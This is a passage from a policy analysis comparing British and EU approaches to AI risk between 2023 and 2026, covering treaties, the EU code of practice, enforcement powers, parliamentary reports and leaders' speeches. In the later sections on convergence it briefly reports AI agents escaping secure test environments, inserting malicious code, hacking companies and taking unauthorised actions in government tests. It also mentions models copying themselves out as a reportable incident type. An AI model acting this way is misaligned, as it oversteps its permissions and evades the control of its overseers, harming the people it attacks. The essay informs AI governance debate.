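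Britain also helped to write a human rights treaty on AI. The treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the EU, which Britain helped to found and which is responsible for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the United States all signed that day. Governments that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks that AI systems pose to these, and give people ways to challenge harmful decisions. Schwab and colleagues call it the only binding international treaty on AI, and report that it doesn't mention loss of control or AI helping with weapons of mass destruction.

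A Labour minister signed the treaty, so the signature doesn't show what Sunak's government cared about most. But British diplomats had been negotiating the text since 2022, throughout the British turn. The treaty was also easy for Britain to support, because a signature isn't binding until a country ratifies and British law already protected most of the rights concerned. The treaty shows that British ministers accepted framing AI's risks in terms of rights, though none of them built an AI policy around that framing.

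### What researchers have measured

Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, studied how people in and around the EU institutions discussed the risks of AI. They examined policy-related documents and media articles from the period around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. They combined close reading with the guided version of BERTopic, a program that groups passages of similar meaning into topics. In this version, researchers give the program some themes to look for.

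The study found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education about AI, and what happens when risks occur at scale. Neither extinction nor discrimination is on that list, which suggests that the EU debate was not only about rights. Worry about cyberattacks and large-scale harm would have been familiar in London. But the study includes no British texts, so it cannot show how far apart the two sides were. It also mixes official documents with journalism, which makes it hard to separate what officials said from what reporters wrote about.

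Two other studies focus on official texts, and both found more continuity. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, examined eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. The early ones dwelt on ethics, data and risks to vulnerable groups, and the later ones on enforcement and paperwork. Risk and data protection stayed prominent in both periods, while the environment and the future of work faded. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research centre where Goldmann works, reports that they found the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed after ChatGPT. Members kept presenting AI as something politicians could govern with coordinated rules.

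These findings are evidence against the claim that the contrast was overstated. British ministers changed their account of AI within a few months in 2023, while members of the European Parliament fitted the same technology into an account they already had. This does not contradict the findings of Kajava and colleagues, since new topics can enter a debate without changing its basic story.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports a similar result for the public debate in Sweden. Its researchers read argumentative articles about AI and found more emphasis on short-term risks after ChatGPT's release, but little interest in long-term ones. They expected different results among AI developers and computer scientists in the United States. The study covers commentators in only one country, and they do not speak for its government.

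Nobody appears to have coded British and EU statements on AI risk from 2023 using a single scheme. Some of the studies that might have done so leave Britain out. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), for example, classifies the risks named in EU, American and Chinese policy. Two studies from 2026 compare Britain and the EU, but both measure something else.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) coded 19 British and 18 EU documents to find out how public bodies should check the AI they rely on. Both sets call for testing and oversight. The British documents mostly make public bodies responsible for checking their own use of AI, while the EU documents place more of the testing on the companies that supply it. This difference in who does the checking is weak evidence of which dangers either side feared.

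Schwab and colleagues come closer, because they recorded whether each provision covered loss of control, weapons of mass destruction or fundamental rights. They found that British documents name more kinds of risk than those of any jurisdiction outside the EU. Only two documents in their sample call for "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model helps someone do a dangerous task compared with the tools they already had. One comes from AISI and the other is the EU's code of practice for developers. So on extreme risks, Britain and the EU resemble each other more than they resemble almost any other jurisdiction.

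British documents only make recommendations, while EU law binds the developer. However, Schwab and colleagues' results describe the rules in July 2026, after three years in which each side could learn from the other. They also left out national security, where much British work on AI takes place, and based their categories partly on the AI Act, which they acknowledge makes the EU look more thorough.

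A fairer test would be to remove the names from speeches, press releases and policy papers from both sides between April and December 2023, then have several readers record which harm came first in each text and how much space each harm got. Without such a study, the case for a difference in emphasis depends on reading individual texts, and critics can cite von der Leyen's speech as a counterexample.

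### France, Germany, Italy and Spain

Continental Europe was also seriously divided over general-purpose models. In a short joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lay in how people used AI and not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate uses. They proposed that developers of foundation models publish "model cards" describing their models' capabilities and limits, and follow codes of conduct. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation" and wanted no penalties at first. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied for something similar.

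Spain, as chair of the member states' talks, had backed the stricter plan that the three governments rejected. The chair has to find a compromise with the Parliament, so Spain's support is only partial evidence of what its ministers wanted. Three days after negotiators reached a deal on the Act, President Macron complained that the EU was going to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent. France still voted for the law in February 2024, as did every other member state.

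Italy was itself divided. Its data protection authority had taken tougher action against ChatGPT than any other regulator in Europe, yet its government signed a paper calling for self-regulation. An independent authority enforcing privacy law can easily reach the opposite conclusion from a cabinet hoping for a national AI industry.

French and German ministers were closer to Sunak than to the European Parliament on regulating models, since he did not want binding rules either. But he justified testing frontier models by pointing to catastrophic dangers, whereas they mainly wanted to protect European developers from heavy rules. France and Germany still rely on the EU for most of their rules on these models. Schwab and colleagues looked in official definitions for six features of general-purpose AI, such as large scale and the ability to do many tasks. The EU's definitions cover all six, while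 France's and Germany's own definitions cover one each.

### What is left of the contrast

Shared words can still mean different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear close together in official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. In the EU texts, "safety" was most strongly linked to "health", and the next four terms included "trustworthy AI" and "internal market". The most influential terms in the EU word network concerned product certification, such as "conformity assessment". In the American texts, the words closest to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability". The EU result partly reflects the sample, because the AI Act is a product law and uses such language. The study also did not cover Britain. But when Sunak named a summit and an institute after "AI safety", he was referring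 mainly to dangerous capabilities in a few models, not to the kind of safety an EU official would mean when writing about a medical device.

Funding also suggests that Britain gave extreme risk a higher priority in its spending than the EU did. Britain's taskforce had £100 million. The EU's AI Office opened in 2024 with about €46 million, and had to supervise general-purpose models, help apply the rest of the AI Act and promote European AI. The comparison is rough because national authorities enforce much of the Act at their own expense.

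Frontier risk was also more central to Britain's initiatives than to the EU's. The AI Act's chapter on the most capable models is demanding, but the Act would still be recognisable without it. Britain would not have held the Bletchley summit or set up the AI Safety Institute without concern about frontier risk.

The popular contrast, in which Britain feared extinction while Europe cared about rights, is too strong. European leaders repeated the warning about extinction, British regulators protected privacy, and the largest EU governments opposed strict rules for powerful models. Mei and Sag are also correct that much of the AI Act is ordinary risk management. Sunak's government and the EU institutions did have different priorities in the second half of 2023, but that is a smaller difference than a clash between two political cultures, and a decision by a few people in Downing Street could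 have been enough to produce it.

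## Have the two sides converged since 2024?

British and EU leaders now warn of much the same dangers, but their laws have diverged. In the autumn of 2026 Ursula von der Leyen and Prime Minister Andy Burnham both spoke about AI systems that improve themselves and wanted closer checks on the most powerful models. By then the EU could order a company to withdraw such a model from the European market and fine it for refusing. The British government, which had warned of these dangers first, could not require a company to let it examine a model.

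### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives few details. The Commission asked independent experts to write the details into a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the Act, and the rest have to demonstrate compliance another way.

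The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

Sunak had listed weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and loss of control in his October 2023 speech. Discrimination, which Margrethe Vestager had thought a much more likely danger than extinction, is not one of the four. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide whether their model poses one. Rights groups objected to ranking the risks this way while the experts were still drafting.

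Under the code, a developer first defines levels of risk and decides which it will accept. It then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators, and compares the results with those levels. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The weak point is that the developer sets the levels itself, so a careless one could accept too much risk and still pass.

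The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the Act does not. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious security breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company's systems. It has ten days after a death and fifteen after a breach of fundamental rights. The order partly reflects how fast each kind of harm can spread, but it also fits how British officials framed AI risks in 2023.

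Some of the experts had worked on the British side first. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit, chaired the group on technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up AISI. Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally. Sunak's government did not act on that paper's call for binding rules, but two years later Anderljung was helping the EU apply its own binding rules.

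OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act, which Meta still has to obey.

### What the EU enforced and what it postponed

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

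The Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the EU market, so a company that uses a model only inside its own laboratory can fall outside the Act. This gap mattered in 2026 because some of that summer's worst incidents involved unreleased models.

EU legislators also amended the Act in 2026 through the digital omnibus, a law the Commission had proposed to simplify the rules. They postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and gave makers of products with built-in AI, such as medical devices, until August 2028. They did this partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. They also banned AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

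The EU will have been enforcing its rules for frontier models for sixteen months before the makers of hiring software have to check it for bias. Some protections for people's rights already apply, though. The AI Act's bans, including the one on reading employees' emotions, have applied since February 2025, and the GDPR still covers automated decisions.

### "Pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her 2023 State of the Union speech and proposed a global panel to study AI's risks and benefits. She went further in the same annual speech on 16 September 2026. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing dangers from models that improve themselves. She mentioned AI agents that had escaped from their test environments and inserted malicious code,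 and she called for Europe to "pace the frontier", or help slow the development of the most advanced models.

Von der Leyen's justification closely resembled Sunak's. He had said in June 2023 that the pioneers of AI were warning about its dangers. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

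The measures she announced were modest. *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission's summary of the speech, lists a meeting with the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts" to pace frontier development. This would leave the companies to set the pace, with the Commission's help. The summary also lists more work with "like-minded partners" on model evaluation, verification and early warning, and in the speech von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners. An EU leader was now proposing to work with Britain on evaluating models, which Sunak had chosen to do instead of passing a law.

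She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place", but she also wanted more AI in factories, hospitals and farms, and she announced a law on children's use of social media and chatbots. She no longer thought that Europe had to build the leading models itself to benefit from them. Slower progress at the frontier would suit Europe, since its companies would have more time to catch up or to put existing models to use. This makes her warning easier for her to give than it would be for an American president, though it doesn't make it insincere.

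Several people who follow EU policy disliked the speech. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, said she was "not thrilled" to hear the rhetoric of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "copied almost wholesale". Her objection matters because a regulator who adopts a company's description of the danger may also adopt its preferred remedy, and companies already ahead have something to gain from a slower race. But the Commission had its own reasons for alarm by September, and under the AI Act it can check what the companies tell it.

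Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory thought the speech hypocritical because von der Leyen had praised guardrails while the Commission "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook", meaning the omnibus. His complaint is fair for hiring software and other high-risk uses, but less convincing for the most powerful models, because legislators did not delay the rules for those. Together, the speech and the omnibus suggest that the Commission had come to treat frontier models as more urgent than the everyday uses it had put first in 2021.

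Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who had helped shape the Act's rules on powerful models, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no clear red lines and no answer to what it would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament gave the speech a mixed reception, and that sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside the EU.

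Another sign of the change in language comes from the European Group on Ethics, whose earlier work fed into the 2019 ethics guidelines. In November 2026 it published new advice to the Commission, which the Ethics Advice Mechanism's website lists as *The next phase of artificial intelligence: Governing for safety, security and human agency*. A title is weak evidence, but an adviser to the British government could have chosen the same one in 2023.

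### The bill Britain never introduced

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech but published no bill. Ministers then talked of a broader law that would also cover copyright, which gave them more people to satisfy. Labour sources also said they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. Ministers still had not introduced a bill by September 2026, as Heaton (2026) notes in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*.

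Members of both Houses were losing patience. In a Lords debate on 4 June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer said that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action". The peer was thinking of job seekers, benefit claimants, teachers and teenagers, and rejected the idea that a country must choose between regulation and innovation.

Burnham replaced Starmer in July. Starmer had hoped that AI would help deliver economic growth, whereas Burnham's stated priorities were the cost of living, regional devolution and social care. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Burnham spread responsibility for technology across several departments. More departments now had a say in any AI law, but AI also had more senior representation in government. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became minister for AI on 20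 July, with a right to attend Cabinet and a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department.

That autumn Narayan said he would not legislate just for the sake of having a bill. He was more guarded in writing. When the chair of the House of Commons business committee asked about the government's approach, Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left unclear whether the government intended to legislate. Two weeks later, Breese reported that the government had not decided which risks any rules should cover.

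### Two parliamentary reports

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, one of two Westminster committees that tried to settle the question, made a case for regulation on 14 September that would have fitted easily into the European Parliament's debates of 2023. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and scans faces in public without consent. The committee's MPs and peers wanted an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. They also complained that large developers can pass legal responsibility on to the smaller organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often cannot detect the risks.

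Some of the proposals from the committee of MPs and peers closely resemble the AI Act. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations, including a duty on developers to look for risks and a ban on software that infers people's emotions. The committee's chair, Labour MP Alex Sobel, had introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier. In 2023, rights campaigners and people who feared extinction had competed for ministers' attention, but Sobel worked for both causes within a week.

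The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began with frontier risks. On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told it why they had left over safety, and members then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI staff and senior officials spoke last. The next day, the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long inquiry, citing whistleblowers, resignations and warnings from security officials.

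Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. The MPs praised AISI but pointed out that it "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. They identified ten gaps in British rules:

1. no definition of acceptable harm
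2. no legal power to demand access to a model
3. no independent check on companies' safety claims
4. weak controls on training, containment and use inside a company before release
5. no duty to provide safety evidence before release
6. no mandatory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's use
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a company lets anyone download a model
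9. weak liability and redress for people who suffer harm
10. weak protection for whistleblowers

The EU at least partly addresses most of these. It can demand access to a model and have it withdrawn, it requires companies to report incidents, and since August its whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. But its rules on the use of models inside a company are weak too, and the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The MPs began with loss of control and cyberattacks and did not set out to copy Brussels, but parts of their list resemble the AI Act.

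They thought one law would not be enough, and suggested combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a "digital rights framework" with protections and remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Rights were a small part of the plan. The chapter on digital rights takes up about two pages, compared with about fourteen for the chapter on the ten gaps.

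### Burnham's four principles

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). De Zoete had arranged the companies' first briefings for Downing Street in 2023. The directors were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that it "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models.

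De Zoete and Burnikell were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. That statement was not a forecast of disaster, but it came from a government body with years of experience testing these models, whereas in 2023 ministers had relied mostly on outside scientists and the companies.

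Burnham read from the letter at a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published that afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
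- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In October 2023 Sunak had put loss of control last, as the most unlikely danger, and told people not to lose sleep over it. Burnham put human control first and called the approach of self-improving AI "a dangerous tipping point", though he too said it was "not all doom". British language about loss of control was therefore stronger in 2026 than at the height of the British turn in 2023. None of the four principles mentions discrimination, privacy or a right to challenge a decision.

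Burnham plans to pursue them through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. Britain chairs it in 2027, and he wants G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other governments. At home he set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but did not promise a law on frontier models. He also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

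Six days later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, came close to ruling out such a law. He told the BBC that it was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He feared that Britain would lose access to the newest models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he specifically rejected a legal requirement for independent tests, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Burnham had made independent checks one of his principles the same week.

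Reynolds was wrong about which companies a law can cover, since the AI Act already applies to American companies that sell in Europe. His argument about bargaining power was stronger, because OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the EU's rules to keep a market of 450 million people, and Britain's is less than a sixth of that size. But even without such a law, Britain had temporarily lost access to Anthropic's best models in June because the American government ordered it. Avoiding regulation may keep the companies friendly without protecting Britain from decisions by the American government.

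### Who can do what

| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on frontier models | None; Labour has promised them since 2024 | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Testing capacity | A large specialist team at AISI, which needs developers' consent to test unreleased models | A smaller team at the AI Office; the Commission can demand access and appoint outside experts |
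| Power to stop a model | None designed for AI | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and fine it for refusing |
| Rights remedies | Data protection, equality and human rights law, through the courts and several regulators | Similar laws, plus the AI Act's bans and a right to complain; most high-risk rules apply from December 2027 |

Suppose a large developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. If the model is on the EU market, the developer has to report the incident to the Commission, within days if it has signed the code. The Commission can then ask for documents, test the model and seek its withdrawal. In Britain the developer has no such duty, though it may well tell AISI voluntarily. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has yet to pass, the hospital would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours,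 but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

A job applicant rejected by an algorithm would notice much less difference between Manchester and Berlin. Applicants in both cities can use data protection and equality law, and the extra duties on makers of hiring software do not apply in Berlin yet. The two sides have moved closer on everyday harms partly because the EU delayed its rules.

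### Why the language converged

Politicians on both sides cited the incidents of 2026 as a reason for their alarm. That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, staff had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the result does not show how often a normal product would do this. Still, even a government laboratory that specialises in such dangers had briefly lost control of its tests.

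The incidents fit the timing of the speeches, happening within months of von der Leyen's warning and Burnham's, and the business committee mentioned them too. They also turned loss of control from a hypothetical danger into a series of events with dates and victims, the kind of harm EU officials were used to regulating. But they cannot explain the code of practice, which named loss of control a year earlier, or Britain's response in 2023, when Sunak acted on warnings alone.

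Another possible cause is the laboratories' calls for a slower pace. Von der Leyen cited the company chiefs directly, and Burnham spoke to Amodei and Demis Hassabis the day before AISI's directors wrote their letter. However, leaders of the same companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and von der Leyen responded by proposing an expert panel, not a slower pace. Brussels seems to have taken the warnings more seriously once events supported them. The effects of the warnings and the incidents are hard to separate completely, because most of the incidents happened at the companies calling for restraint, and the public learned about several of them from those companies.

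Cooperation between regulators probably had more effect on the law than on politicians' speeches. AISI and the EU's AI Office have belonged to an international network of such bodies since November 2024, and people who had worked on British policy helped to write the EU's code. This would explain why the code and AISI's tests cover such similar dangers. Cooperation is a poor explanation for the political alarm of 2026, because von der Leyen presented closer work with Britain as a response to the danger.

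### What still differs

The EU treats a frontier model partly as a product that companies may sell if they meet certain duties. British ministers treat it mainly as a matter of national security and diplomacy, to handle through AISI, the intelligence agencies and talks with other governments. The Commission has strong legal powers but fewer specialists who can tell whether a company's safety report is any good. AISI has the specialists but needs the consent of companies and, as the American restrictions of June and September showed, of the US government.

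Britain's next step also depends more on other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global limits that prevent a loss of control, but needs the United States and China to take part. Either could refuse or insist on something vague, as governments often do in a group that works by consensus. Burnham has said that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, which is a good argument for acting at home before then.

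The older difference over rights has narrowed but remains. The Commission could in principle act against a frontier model that discriminates on a large scale. A British minister who wanted to act on the same problem would have to leave it to the equality and data protection regulators, because AISI gave up its work on bias in 2025 and Burnham's four principles do not cover it.
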